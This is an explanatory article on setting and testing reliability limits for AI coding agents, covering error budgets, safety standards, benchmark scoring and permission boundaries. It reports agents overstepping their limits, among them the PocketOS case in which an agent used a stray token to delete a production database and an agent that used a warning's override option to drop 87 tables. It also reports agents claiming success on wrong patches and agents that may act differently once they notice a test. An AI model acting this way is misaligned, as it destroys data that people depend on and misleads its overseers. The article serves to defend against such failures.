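Releases can't use the whole error budget, either. *Applying the Escalation Policy* (Tipton and Bramley, 2018) considers a service with a 99.9% target that uses half its budget on background errors. The same split would leave the shop 21.6 minutes, or one bad release. At Google, network outages and data centre failures also count against the budget, so an agent's releases may have to wait because of a fault the agent didn't cause.

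Google's *Example Error Budget Policy* halts releases when a service has exceeded its error budget for the past four weeks. According to Real Python's *error budget*, fixes for the most urgent problems and for security are exempt, and releases resume when the budget is positive again. Google describes the policy as permission to concentrate on reliability, not as a punishment. Google Cloud (2018) calls a release freeze a last resort and suggests that a team might instead agree to spend more time on reliability and less on new features.

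*The CASE Framework* (2026) proposes a less abrupt option for agents, giving them more freedom while plenty of the error budget remains and sending more of their work to human reviewers as it runs down. Under this scheme, agents also use up the budget when they break policies, exceed their assigned scope or overrun on cost. Google similarly treats a reliability target as a maximum as well as a minimum, because a service that is far more reliable than it needs to be has probably missed chances to improve. This reasoning suits short outages but not irreversible harm, where a year without incidents may only mean that a rare accident has not happened yet.

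### Why irreversible harm needs its own cap

Deleting the customer records and their backups would cost $10 million and has a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening in each migration. The average loss is therefore $100 per migration, the same as for the wrong languages. A check that catches half of either error saves an average of $50 per migration, so the break-even rule gives both errors the same priority.

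If agents run 200 migrations a month, the average loss from deletions is $20,000 a month. The shop can't treat this as a routine expense, because in any given month it will lose either nothing or $10 million, and a $10 million loss may put it out of business. At 200 migrations a month, the chance of a deletion is 2.4% in a year and 21% over ten years. At 1,000 a month, it is 11% in a year and 70% over ten.

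To set a cap, the shop starts with the total risk it will tolerate. If that is 1 in 1,000 per year, the present risk of 2.4% has to fall by a factor of 24. Lundteigen calls this the risk reduction factor and divides it among independent safeguards. At 200 migrations a month, a separate backup that fails once in 100 times the shop needs it would be enough by itself. At 1,000 a month, the required factor is about 120, so the shop would need something more. The calculation also assumes that the agent cannot reach the backup. If it can delete both the data and the backup, the backup does not count as a separate safeguard.

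Lundteigen describes a method from the process industries that credits an ordinary control system with reducing a risk by at most a factor of ten, because a larger reduction is the level expected of purpose-built safety equipment. The same caution seems sensible for a written instruction telling an agent not to delete anything.

Checking actions one by one can miss their combined effect. If each of 100 agents may send 500 emails without approval, together they can send 50,000. *The Irreversibility Budget* (2026) proposes that the system add each irreversible action to a shared total before an agent takes it, and block the action if the total would exceed the group's limit. In the paper's tests, separate checks approved every action and still let the total exceed the limit by up to 48 times. The shared total stayed within the limit in every run where each action was counted at the correct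 amount. The paper leaves open how to set those amounts cautiously when one action depends on another.

### Targets in aviation and in IEC 61508

Aviation has set limits by severity for decades. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), published by the US aviation regulator, the FAA, gives guidance on how likely each failure of an airliner's systems may be. A "major" failure, such as one that significantly increases the crew's workload, should have a probability of no more than about 1 in 100,000 per flight hour. The figure is 1 in 10 million for a "hazardous" failure, which might kill or seriously injure a small number of people, and 1 in a billion for a "catastrophic" one, which would kill several people and usually destroy the aircraft.

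The last number comes from a rough calculation by British regulators working on Concorde. They wanted the total probability of catastrophic failures from aircraft systems to be no more than 1 in 10 million per flight hour. Analysing every hazard to prove this was impractical, so they assumed there were at most 100 ways for such a failure to happen and divided the limit by 100. The shop could do the same: if it can think of ten ways to lose its customer records for good, each gets a tenth of the cap, or 1 in 10,000 per year.

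The FAA doesn't accept a calculated probability of 1 in a billion if experience indicates that the failure can happen. It also requires that no single failure be catastrophic, and engineers must assume that any single part can fail on any flight, however unlikely that is. The equivalent rule for the shop is that one wrong command must never be able to destroy the records and every backup. The shop can check this without estimating a probability.

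IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, covers electronic safety systems such as one that closes a valve when the pressure in a tank gets too high. In a draft of the standard, IEC (1997) defines four safety integrity levels:

| Level | Chance of failing when needed, for systems that rarely act | Dangerous failures per hour, for systems that act often or continuously |
|---|---|---|
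| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million |

Lundteigen gives the same bands, citing the 2010 edition. Rabanser and colleagues mistakenly state that level 4 requires a failure probability below 1 in 100,000. The requirement is below 1 in 10,000, and 1 in 100,000 is the lowest figure that IEC allows anyone to claim for a single system. Rabanser and colleagues also describe the FAA as aiming for one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, but the FAA applies that figure to each type of failure and says that its numbers are not accident-rate goals. These errors don't affect their measurements of AI agents, but they could mislead a team that copied the figures into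 a policy.

Copying the figures would be a mistake in any case. The left-hand column is for systems that have to act less than once a year on average, so an agent that gets 1 action in 1,000 wrong does not belong near level 3, though its error rate might suggest it. A level 1 system that has to act once a year would fail about once a decade at worst, while the shop's agent takes 10,000 actions a month and gets ten of them wrong. IEC also accepts that engineers can calculate reliability only for hardware. It asks for judgement and good working methods to deal with design faults, and an agent overlooking a table is much more like a design fault than a hardware failure such as a worn-out valve.

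One of IEC's rules does transfer well to agents. If two functions are not sufficiently independent, the designer must apply the stricter level to both. By that logic, an agent that works in a sandbox but holds a password for the live database should meet the production limit.

### Who may change the limit

At Google, product managers choose the reliability target, and their own launches stop when the error budget runs out. Google notes that this only works if the reliability engineers have the authority to stop a launch. Google also allows a team that struggles to launch features to loosen its target.

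Loosening the limit needs some care, because a developer whose release is stuck has an incentive to decide that 99.5% is enough. The shop could make one person responsible for both the harm and the schedule, have that person record the reason for any change, and let a looser limit take effect only in the next period. The agent should not have permission to edit the file that contains the limit.

### Guessed costs and uncounted harm

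The break-even rule is useful even when the exact cost of an error is unknown. That cost can be hard to estimate. Google can put a price on failures in its advertising system because each one loses revenue, but it says this is harder for other services. The rule can instead be used to find how much an error must cost for review to be worthwhile. With p = 4.9%, d = 0.5 and R = $15, review saves money if an average error costs more than $612, so the shop only needs to judge whether the cost is above or below that figure. If the reviewer catches just 10% of errors, the threshold rises to about $3,060. Errors in these estimates matter only when the cost is close to the threshold, and then the wrong choice costs little on average.

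Rare disasters are a more serious problem because their probability is hard to estimate. If the chance of deleting the customer records is 1 in 10,000 rather than 1 in 100,000, the expected loss rises from $100 to $1,000 per migration, far more than anything else on the list. A year of 2,400 migrations without a deletion would hardly help the shop tell which figure is right, so the result would depend mostly on the least certain number in the calculation. This is a good reason not to rely on an average for such errors. It also makes the numerical cap less reliable, but the rule against single failures still holds because it doesn't depend on the probability.

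The formula may also leave out costs that fall on customers. In Google's example, a service with $1 million in revenue would gain $1 million × 0.09% = $900 by raising its availability from 99.9% to 99.99%, so the company should pay up to $900 for the improvement. That calculation counts only the company's revenue. The customer with the faulty heater might lose far more than the shop earned from the sale. If an error costs the shop $500 and its customers $4,500, counting both should lower the threshold for review from 6% to 0.6%. An average can also hide how errors are distributed across customers. All 40,000 customers with wrong entries had asked for a language other than English.

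Safety engineers have two partial answers. The first is the FAA's, which grades a failure by its effect on the aircraft and the people on board, not by the airline's losses. The second is a British principle called ALARP, or "as low as reasonably practicable". Lundteigen explains that some risks are always unacceptable and some are low enough to ignore. For those in between, an organisation must keep adding safeguards until the cost of another would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit, which means spending beyond the break-even point. If the shop took "grossly disproportionate" to mean three times the benefit, it would review changes where an error costs $500 whenever the chance of error was above 2%, instead of 6%. Lundteigen adds that the level of risk low enough to ignore may be somewhat higher in workplaces where the workers are trained and no outsiders are exposed. A shop's customers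 have no such training and haven't agreed to the risk, so a limit that suits an internal tool may be too loose for them.

### "No worse than the people it replaces"

All the limits so far are absolute, so the 43.2-minute limit is the same whether an agent or a person caused the outage. Many people would find a comparative standard more natural, under which an agent is acceptable if it makes no more errors than the people who would otherwise do the work.

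The two standards can give different results. Suppose the shop's developers make 40 releases a month and 3% are bad, while its agents make 200 and 2% are bad. The agents are better per release, but they cause four bad releases a month compared with the developers' 1.2, so customers notice more outages. At 20 minutes each, four outages exceed the error budget.

However, if the shop needs 200 releases a month anyway, developers working at their usual error rate would cause six bad ones. Rejecting the agents because they exceed the budget would leave customers worse off. The decision depends on whether the agents replace existing work or add to it. The shop can compare error rates to decide who should do the work, and use the budget to decide how much of it to release. At a 2% error rate and 20 minutes per outage, 108 agent releases a month would use up the budget on average, leaving no margin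 for months with more outages than expected.

The comparison must also account for the checks on each worker's output. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time may be a useful assistant when a person approves its work, yet unacceptable when it acts alone. A developer's 3% error rate probably reflects a colleague's review, so comparing it with an unreviewed agent's rate is fair only if the team intends to drop the review. An agent's error rate with review is little guide to what would happen without it.

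The comparative standard is not much use for irreversible harm. Most companies have never had a developer delete the live database and all its backups, so they have no human rate to compare with. The human rate is also a poor target, because an agent that wiped live databases as often as people do would meet it and still harm customers like Resend's.

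## Testing whether an agent stays within the limit

Vendors usually advertise one score, the share of tasks an agent completes in a standard test. The shop can't use that score to check whether the agent stays within its limits on bad releases, wrong records and deleted data, because the score doesn't measure any of them.

### One try or five

Researchers who run each task several times use two other scores. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* tries succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all *k* succeed. If the tries are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, then

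pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

If each of five independent tries has a 90% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds (pass@5) is 99.999%, and the chance that all five succeed (pass^5) is 59%. Pass@5 suits work where a person or a test can pick out a successful try, as when a developer asks for five versions of a function and keeps one that passes the tests. Pass^5 suits repeated jobs where every run has to succeed, such as a nightly import of prices that has to work every weekday.

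Nobody knows *p* in advance, so a team estimates both scores from *n* runs, of which *c* succeeded. *Beyond Pass@k* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual estimate of pass@k as 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick *k* runs out of *n*. The matching estimate of pass^k is C(c, k) / C(n, k). If 9 of 10 runs succeed, there are 252 ways to pick five of the ten runs, and 126 of these leave out the failed run, so the estimate of pass^5 is 50%. Every set of five contains a success, so the estimate of pass@5 is 100%.

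Jiang and colleagues warn that some software misapplies this formula by counting each automated test of a single submission as a separate try. A submission that passes 4 of its 10 tests then gets a pass@5 of 97.6%, and one that passes 2 of 5 gets 100%, though neither submission works. Most of their figures come from simulated agents. They also ran Claude Code once on each of five real tasks. It passed an average of 80% of the tests per task but solved only one task completely.

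### Errors over many steps

A long task gives an agent many chances to go wrong. If it gets each step right 99% of the time and one wrong step ruins the job, it has a 37% chance (0.99^100) of finishing 100 steps correctly. The chance of success falls below half after 69 steps. To finish 100 steps correctly 95% of the time, the agent would need to get each step right 99.95% of the time.

This is too pessimistic for most software work, because agents notice and repair some of their mistakes. If an agent makes errors in 1% of its steps but repairs nine out of ten of them, only 0.1% of its steps stay wrong, and its chance of finishing 100 steps rises to 90%. Claude made repairs like these in the AI-written codebase that *Between the Commits* examined. But an agent can't repair a step that destroys the only copy of something, so the team should use the error rate before repairs for such steps.

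Clustered errors also cause fewer tasks to fail. If an agent gets 10% of its steps wrong in one task out of ten and none wrong in the other nine, its error rate per step is still 1%, but it finishes about 90% of its 100-step tasks correctly. The shop therefore needs to run whole migrations and count how many succeed to find out how many will work.

### Four kinds of reliability

The most thorough attempt to go beyond a single score is the Princeton University study by Rabanser and colleagues, who split reliability into four dimensions:

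| Dimension | What the test checks | Main score, from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs give the same result, by a similar route and at a similar cost | The average of separate scores for result, route and cost |
| Robustness | Whether the agent copes with broken tools, changed data formats and reworded requests | Accuracy under each change ÷ normal accuracy, capped at 1 and averaged |
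| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results | 1 − the average of (c − y)² |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how badly | 1 − chance of a violation × average severity of a violation |

In the third row, *c* is the agent's confidence that it succeeded, and *y* is 1 if it did and 0 if it didn't. An agent that always reports 100% confidence and is right 44% of the time scores 0.44. An agent that always reports 80% confidence and succeeds 80% of the time scores 0.84 and is perfectly calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches its success rate. But because it reports the same confidence for every task, the shop can't tell which fifth of its work to check. For that, the agent needs what Rabanser and colleagues call discrimination, which they measure as the chance that a task it completed has a higher confidence rating than one it failed.

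The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks (standard sets of tasks). GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web and working with files. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, and they used only 26 of its 50 tasks because earlier research had found errors in the other 24. Each agent tried every task five times. The researchers also reworded each request five ways, made tools fail 20% of the time, and changed the format of the data. A language model judged whether the agent had broken any rules.

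Calibration improved noticeably in the newer models, which also broke fewer rules. Most models already handled broken tools and altered formats nearly as well as normal conditions. But consistency remained low, and agents that could solve a task often failed it on another run. Many also did worse when only the wording of the request changed, although the latest models handled this modestly better. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where it got worse in some of the newest models. Overall reliability, which averages the first three dimensions, rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA.

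Neither benchmark involves writing or deploying software, and all 15 models have newer successors, so the shop can't take its own error rates from this study. The shop can still copy the method, for example by giving the agent the same migration request in five different wordings. Rabanser and colleagues set the models' randomness to zero where they could, and note that agents may be less consistent at ordinary settings.

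The safety score has the weakness that Kaplan and Garrick saw in multiplying probability by damage. It gives a minor violation a weight of 0.25, a medium one 0.5 and a severe one 1. Suppose one agent commits a minor violation in 10% of tasks and another commits a severe one in 2.5%:

1 − 0.10 × 0.25 = 0.975

1 − 0.025 × 1 = 0.975

The two agents' scores are equal, but over 200 changes a month the first would commit 20 minor violations, such as saving a file in the wrong folder, while the second would commit five severe ones, such as publishing customers' addresses. The weights treat a severe violation as only four times as bad as a minor one, whereas the shop estimates that deleting the customer records costs 2,000 times as much as filling in the wrong languages.

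Averaging safety with other measures would hide the problem further. If safety counted for a quarter of the overall score, a rise in severe violations from 2.5% to 10% of tasks would lower the score by only 0.019, and slightly better robustness could offset that. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the average for this reason and treat any decline in it as a breach of a hard limit.

### Confident and wrong

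Silent errors are harder to test for because the agent reports success. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) measured how often this happens in coding, using 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real bug reports in open-source Python projects. Four models tried to fix each bug five times, and Mehta compared how often they submitted a patch (an edit to the code) with how often the patch passed the project's tests.

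| Model | Runs that submitted a patch | Runs that fixed the bug | Tasks with five patches, all wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 97% | 65% | 7 of 50 |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 44% | 19 of 50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70% | 50% | 4 of 50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99% | 18% | 33 of 50 |

Ranking the agents only by how often they finished would put GPT-5 first and Gemini last, although Gemini fixed more bugs than GPT-5. Subtracting the second column from the first gives the share of runs that submitted a wrong patch, which is 32% for Claude and 20% for Gemini. Claude fixed more bugs than Gemini, but Gemini comes out ahead if a wrong patch does more than 1.25 times as much harm as a correct one does good, assuming that a run with no patch does no harm. For the shop, a run with no patch is roughly the safe, reported failure for which it set a limit of 5%, and a wrong patch may be much worse.

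The failures were also concentrated in particular tasks. If GPT-5 had a 44% chance of success on every task, it would have failed all five runs on about 3 of the 50 tasks, but it failed all five on 19. Claude fixed the bug in all five runs on 27 tasks, a pass^5 of 54%, whereas raising its 65% average success rate to the fifth power gives 12%. A team should therefore calculate pass^k for each task and then average the results.

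Mehta argues that agents repeat the same misreading of a task, because the five wrong patches for a task resembled each other far more than patches for different tasks did. This comparison is somewhat weak evidence, since any two attempts at one bug will probably edit the same part of the code. But the clustering is still a good reason not to treat agreement between runs as proof that they are correct. The shop might well have found "English" in all five results if it had run its language migration five times.

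Two simple remedies didn't help much. GPT-5's success rate was 44.4% without them, 46.0% when it was asked to explain the bug before editing, and 44.0% when it was asked to write a failing test first. Explaining the bug first didn't help Claude either. In another experiment, Mehta fixed the bug in advance, then gave the agents the original report. Every model edited the already correct code in at least 60% of its runs. The shop's own tests could include a few jobs like this, where the right answer is to change nothing.

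Mehta also found a weak correlation (−0.26) between run length and silent failures, with shorter runs tending to have more of them. If compounding errors were the main cause, longer runs should have done worse. GPT-5 averaged about 10 steps per run and Claude about 53, so GPT-5 may have stopped before it understood some of the bugs.

Neither the models nor the benchmark is current. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 and retired it in February 2026, as Ganhotra (2026) recounts in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*. Such benchmarks can overstate ability when models have seen the answers in training, and understate it when the tests reject correct fixes. Every model failed the same 8 of Mehta's 50 tasks, and faulty tests may explain some of those failures.

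### Would a maintainer merge it?

Code that passes its tests may still be unfit to merge. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project's shared code, to review 296 patches by AI agents for SWE-bench Verified tasks. The maintainers worked on three open-source projects and were not told whether a person or a model had written each patch. They would have rejected roughly half of the agents' patches that passed the tests. Some of these had poor style, but others broke unrelated code or didn't fix the bug.

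That estimate already allows for the maintainers' inconsistency. METR mixed in human-written patches that the projects had previously merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. Without this baseline, the agents would have looked worse than they were. METR also stresses that the agents, which dated from 2024 and 2025, had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor can usually revise a patch after review.

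Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin, has built a benchmark around whether a maintainer would accept a change. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 open-source maintainers helped create it, and each task took 40 hours of effort. The maintainers listed "blockers", faults for which they would refuse a change. A solution with any blocker scores zero, while the others receive a weighted score for overall quality.

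Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) describes a harder version with larger tasks and 43% more blockers. It puts more emphasis on thoroughness, which means meeting unwritten requirements that a good programmer would infer. For example, if a bug report mentions a fault in the language of the shop's order confirmations, and refund notices have the same fault, the agent should fix both.

Claude Opus 5.5 led at first with 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%. The two models had scored 54.6% and 53.3% on the previous version. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 49.1% in November, according to *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026).

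The 49.1% figure is an average quality score, not the share of changes that a maintainer would merge. Solutions with a blocker get zero and the others get at most full marks, so at least 49.1% of Fable's solutions must have been free of blockers, and the true share could be much higher. The standard is also stricter than ordinary practice. In 80% of the tasks, Cognition's reference solution differs from the change that the project merged, and Cognition's audits often found overlooked cases in the projects' own versions. Some human work that maintainers accepted might therefore fail too.

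A team should also test an agent with the settings it plans to use, including the amount of computing allowed per task, because settings affect how well the agent performs. Franzen reports that Fable scored lower at its most expensive setting, which averaged $44.70 per task, than at the setting just below it.

Tests on private work avoid the risk that a model has already seen the answers. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) reports 640 runs, in which eight combinations of model and coding tool each tried ten tasks from companies' private production code eight times. The best combination, Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, succeeded in 38.8% of its runs. Eight runs give a fair idea of how an agent does on one task, but ten tasks are a small sample of companies' work, and a different ten might have given a very different score. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*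 (Hong, 2026), the research group Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees. The shop would probably learn more from testing agents on a hundred of its own past changes than from any of these rankings.

### How many trials without a failure

Suppose the shop does run such a test and sees no serious failures. How low a failure rate can it then claim? If the true rate is *p*, the chance of *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The shop can rule out a rate of *p* with 95% confidence once that chance falls to 5%:

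(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

Showing with 95% confidence that an agent's failure rate is below 1% takes 299 trials without a failure. The 95% means that an agent with a failure rate of 1% or more would pass all 299 trials at most one time in twenty. As an approximation, *n* trials without a failure support a claim that the failure rate is at most 3/*n*.

The last column below uses $6.72 per trial, which Franzen gives as the average cost of a FrontierCode 2.0 task for Fable 5.2 at its "High" setting.

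| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | $400 |
| 1% | 299 | $2,000 |
| 0.4% | 748 | $5,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | $20,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | About 300,000 | $2 million |
| 1 in 2.4 million | About 7.2 million | $48 million |

Two of these rates come from the shop's own limits. To stay within its error budget in 19 months out of 20, the shop can let about 0.4% of its 200 monthly releases go badly wrong. It could test for that rate in about a week. Its limit on the risk of destroying the customer records is 1 in 1,000 per year, or 1 in 2.4 million for each of its 2,400 yearly migrations. Confirming that rate from production instead would take about 3,000 years, because one year without a deletion only supports a claim that the rate is below 3/2,400, or 1 in 800 migrations.

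A test like this can also reject a good agent. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the 1% limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. The shop could decide in advance to allow one failure and run about 470 trials, which supports the same claim and gives that agent a 32% chance of passing. A test has to be much longer than the minimum to pass most acceptable agents.

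### How testing breaks the assumptions

The figures in the table hold only if the trials are independent. If the shop runs 60 tasks five times each, it has 300 trials, but Mehta's results suggest that the agent will succeed every time or fail every time on most tasks. If that were true of every task, the 300 trials would provide no more information than 60, and the shop could rule out a failure rate of 5% instead of 1%. New tasks are therefore more useful than repeats for estimating the overall failure rate. Repeats are useful for measuring reliability on a particular task, because a single success is weak evidence that the next run will succeed. Even five successes out of five are compatible with a failure rate as high as 45% on that task.

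The calculation also assumes that the test catches every failure. If its checks catch only half of all silent errors, 299 trials with no detected failures rule out a true rate of 2% or more, rather than 1% or more.

Repeating the whole test until the agent passes also makes a pass less meaningful. Suppose a developer adjusts the agent's instructions after each failure and starts the 299 trials again. If the adjustments do nothing, an agent with a 1% failure rate still has a 5% chance of passing each time, and a slightly better than even chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts. The developer should keep a fresh set of tasks for the final test and record how many attempts came before it. The 299 trials must also start again when the model is replaced with a new version.

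The trials must also resemble real work. If only 3 of the 299 are migrations, the test gives almost no evidence about migrations, since an agent that ruins most migrations could still get three right by luck. Rabanser and colleagues point out that fixed tests miss the changes real systems go through, such as renamed data fields and updated tools. They recommend tests that vary these things automatically, which would also make it harder for an agent to look up the answers online.

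An agent may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. Fifty customers named "Test User" are a strong clue, and an agent that notices may be more careful than usual, or more reckless if it concludes that nothing in the database matters. Either way, more trials of the same kind would only show how the agent behaves when it suspects a test. A realistic copy of the shop's systems, with jobs taken from the shop's own records, leaves fewer clues, but the shop still can't be sure what the agent has inferred.

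### Testing the dangerous moment

If an accident is rare, the shop can make better use of its trials by creating situations where it might happen. Rabanser and colleagues did something similar by making tools fail 20% of the time, presumably far more often than in normal use.

Suppose an agent comes across a table that looks like a useless duplicate in 1 change out of 1,000. The shop builds 299 different tasks that each contain such a table, and the agent never deletes one that matters. With 95% confidence, it deletes such a table less than 1% of the time, so the combined rate is below

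1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1 in 100,000

The shop has reached that figure with 299 trials instead of 300,000. If it also keeps a backup that the agent can't reach, and restoring from it fails 1 time in 100, the chance of permanent loss drops to 1 in 10 million per change. That is below the cap of 1 in 2.4 million, even if every change is a migration.

This works only if the 1 in 1,000 figure is about right, which the shop would have to check against its records of past changes. The calculation covers only one way the accident could happen. An agent could also lose the records by running a test's clean-up script against the wrong database, and 299 trials with duplicate tables would not measure that risk.

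## Keeping the agent away from production systems

The shop can test what its agent does with a duplicate table, but it can't test every way of losing a database. A boundary also covers the ways nobody has thought of, because it removes the permission they all need. If the agent's account can't delete tables in production, the agent can't delete them through a migration, a clean-up script or a mistyped address.

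A boundary is real if something outside the agent's control, such as a password, firewall or database permission, can block the action whatever the agent believes or intends. Written instructions don't meet this standard because they work only if the agent recognises that they apply and then follows them.

### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. An agent deleted its production database on Friday, April 24, 2026, a date that AI Incident Database's *Railway API* also gives. The founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, described the events a day later:

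1. The agent, Claude Opus 4.6 running in the code editor Cursor, was doing a routine task in staging.
2. It ran into a credential mismatch, meaning that a password or key was not the one the system expected. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume (a virtual disk) at Railway, the company's cloud provider.
3. For that it needed a token, a string of characters that works as a password for programs. It found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created this token to add and remove web addresses.
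4. It sent a single request to Railway's API, the interface through which other programs control the service. The token gave access to everything in the account, and Railway's system carried out the deletion without asking for confirmation.
5. The volume held the production database. Its backups were in the same volume, so they disappeared too. The deletion took nine seconds.

Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but 30 hours later Railway still couldn't say whether the data was recoverable. The newest backup PocketOS could use was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars and the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

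Railway's account agrees about the token and the request, but Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that Railway recovered all the data. Besides the backups that customers set up, the company keeps "disaster backups" at another site. The agent's request had made the backups look unavailable in the customer's dashboard. Abdelwahab doesn't say which copy Railway used for the recovery, though the off-site one seems likely. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that Crane has confirmed the data is back.

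Crane also writes that every Railway token could do everything. Abdelwahab replies that PocketOS could have chosen a token limited to a single project or even a single environment, such as staging, but concedes that Railway's steps for creating a token didn't make this choice obvious and that the easiest route produced the broadest token. A staging-only token would have prevented this deletion. However, the narrower tokens Abdelwahab lists mostly restrict where a program can act, rather than what it can do there. A token for managing the live site's web addresses has to work in production, so it might still have been able to delete a volume. Crane wants tokens restricted by type of operation as well, which would prevent that.

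Railway already had a 48-hour delay on deletions, but only for those made in its dashboard. Another customer had lost a volume to an API deletion on April 13, eleven days before the PocketOS case. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, an employee told that customer that API deletions were immediate and permanent, as the documentation stated. Railway extended the delay to the API only after the PocketOS case, according to its *Undoable volume deletes* (2026).

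### Why a written instruction is not a boundary

The agent had standing instructions from Cursor not to run destructive commands unless the user asked for them, and PocketOS had added its own safety rules. When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Crane concluded that such instructions are "advisory, not enforcing".

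An agent's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted. But if this one is accurate, stricter obedience would not have been enough. An agent that intends to follow the rule "never delete production data" will still delete it if it mistakes the production volume for a staging one. Permissions that deny the agent access to production data would block the deletion even when it makes that mistake.

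Warnings have a similar weakness. Madden points out that when a database tool's warning stops an automated run, the error message often includes the option that overrides it. An agent trying to finish its task may then use that option. In one case, an agent deleted 87 tables this way because a settings file pointed to production. Prisma has since changed its older tool to block the most destructive commands from any agent it detects until a person consents. Madden admits that no tool can stop a program that has the production password from opening its own connection and running any command.

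The same limit applies to Railway's newer connection for agents, which offers a fixed set of tools and keeps no tokens on the developer's disk. It protects the data only if the agent can't also call the API directly. The PocketOS agent had safer routes available and went straight to the API instead, so Abdelwahab's claim that the new connection makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is too strong.

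Instructions are still worth writing, since they probably reduce the number of attempts. But the shop shouldn't count on them for the large reductions in risk needed to meet its cap on irreversible harm.

### What each boundary stops

| Boundary | What it stops | What it costs in convenience |
|---|---|---|
| Separate accounts and passwords | The agent using a developer's powers | Someone else has to run changes in production |
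| Narrow, expiring permissions | A token working for another purpose, or months later | More tokens to manage, and jobs that fail when one expires |
| Network limits | Connections to production, even with a valid password | Downloads and web searches fail until someone allows them |
| Copied or masked data | Damage to real records and, with masking, most leaks | Copies take time to make and go out of date |
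| Read-only access | Changes and deletions, but not leaks | The agent can diagnose a fault but not repair it |
| Delayed deletion | Permanent loss, if someone notices in time | Unwanted data stays around and may cost money |
| Backups out of the agent's reach | Permanent loss of anything older than the last backup | Storage, and regular practice at restoring |

With separate accounts, the shop's agent writes a migration but never runs it on the live database. A deployment service holds the production password and runs the migration after someone merges it. Prisma plans to sell a service like this. An agent would request a migration, and the service would either try it on a copy of the production database or back up the real database and run the migration there. The agent would have a token for making requests but no database password.

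This arrangement stops the agent from deleting the customer records directly, but the deployment service will still run a bad migration with full permissions if it passes every check. The script that writes "English" into 40,000 records would reach production by the approved route. The new version of Prisma labels each step of a migration as additive, widening, data or destructive, so a deployment service could hold back anything destructive until a person has looked at it. The script that overwrites languages might well be labeled "data" and go through.

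Expiry dates greatly reduce the number of tokens an agent can stumble on. Suppose the shop's developers and scripts create ten a day. Little's law gives the number that are valid at any moment, first if each token lasts a year and then if it lasts an hour:

10 a day × 365 days = 3,650 valid tokens

10 a day × 1/24 of a day = about 0.4 valid tokens

If tokens expire after one hour, an agent that searches a developer's files will rarely find one that works. However, a three-hour job then needs a way to renew its token, and the agent must not be able to use that renewal service to request broader access.

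Network limits help when a password has leaked. The shop can set a firewall so that the sandbox reaches only the code store and a few download sites. The firewall has to run outside the sandbox, or the agent may be able to change its settings. Every site on the allowed list is a possible way out, so the list should be short, though developers will complain about it. Network limits also can't separate two systems that share an address. The PocketOS agent was working on a staging environment at Railway, whose API controlled staging and production from the same address. A firewall that let the agent manage staging would also have let it reach production, leaving the token as the only barrier.

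Every invented customer in the shop's sandbox speaks English. A copy of the real customer table would include the 40,000 who chose another language, so the agent or a test might catch the mistake. Masking replaces names, home addresses and email addresses with invented ones and keeps the rest. Replacing the email addresses matters most here, because a mailing program under test would otherwise email real people. Masking is seldom perfect, since a postcode and a date of birth may together identify someone. Someone must also update the masking program whenever the shop adds a field, or the new field will arrive in the sandbox unmasked.

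Read-only access suits an agent that investigates faults in production. The database rejects any change from the agent's account, however the instruction arrives. This is stronger than the check that searched each command for DROP TABLE but missed it inside a script. A read-only agent can still copy customers' addresses somewhere they don't belong. It can also slow the shop down with a heavy search. Many teams would therefore give it a synchronised copy of the database to read from.

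Delayed deletion would have turned the PocketOS disaster into a short outage, since Crane noticed within minutes. It helps less when nobody notices the deletion quickly. If an agent deletes a seldom-used archive at 6 p.m. on a Friday, a 48-hour delay ends at 6 p.m. on Sunday, before anyone is back at work. Delaying deletion also doesn't help with overwritten data, such as the wrong languages.

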